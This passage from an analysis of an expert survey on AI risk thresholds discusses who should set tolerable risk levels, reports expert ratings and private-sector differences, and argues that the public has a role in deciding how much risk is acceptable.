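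Even on a mixed panel, the choice of members can decide the result. Suppose five members would tolerate yearly risks of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 5%, and the panel adopts the middle figure, 0.2%. If the organisers replace the most cautious member with a second one who would accept 5%, the middle figure rises fivefold to 1%, even though no member has changed their mind.

The experts ranked academic and research institutions first among the groups that should provide input (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). The general public came last, at 0.66. Some participants said the public, including those most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute meaningfully.

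Lack of technical expertise is a good reason not to ask the public how likely an attack is, but it doesn't justify excluding them from choosing how much risk to tolerate. A person doesn't need to understand virology to say how much risk of an epidemic they would accept for better medicines. In Denver, officials and residents rated hypothetical bullets without knowing any ballistics. People do need a clear account of the options and time to think, which a short consultation rarely gives them. The OECD's public consultation, held alongside the survey, drew 45 participants, including several AI policy specialists.

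The experts agreed much less about how to justify a threshold than about the need to justify it. They rated the statement that thresholds should rest on explicit arguments 1.42 on average, but gave at most weak support to each proposed basis for a threshold, including expert opinion. The survey defined "expert opinion" as what a diverse set of experts considers an acceptable level of risk, so those who agreed with this basis supported using experts' tolerance for risk, not just their estimates of it.

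Respondents from the private sector were neutral on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others leaned in favour (0.70). Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of companies notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). They made up only about a fifth of the sample, and they may simply have had less faith in risk estimates or in public bodies. But both answers would leave more of the value judgment to companies, and a regulator who relied on industry advisers would probably hear them often.

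A future survey could be more informative if it used separate questions for who should estimate the probability of a harm and who should decide how high a probability is tolerable. If respondents named the same people both times, they would be endorsing the arrangement that Starr warned about. If they named scientists for the first and a legislature or a citizens' panel for the second, governments would have a much clearer idea of what kind of body to set up.
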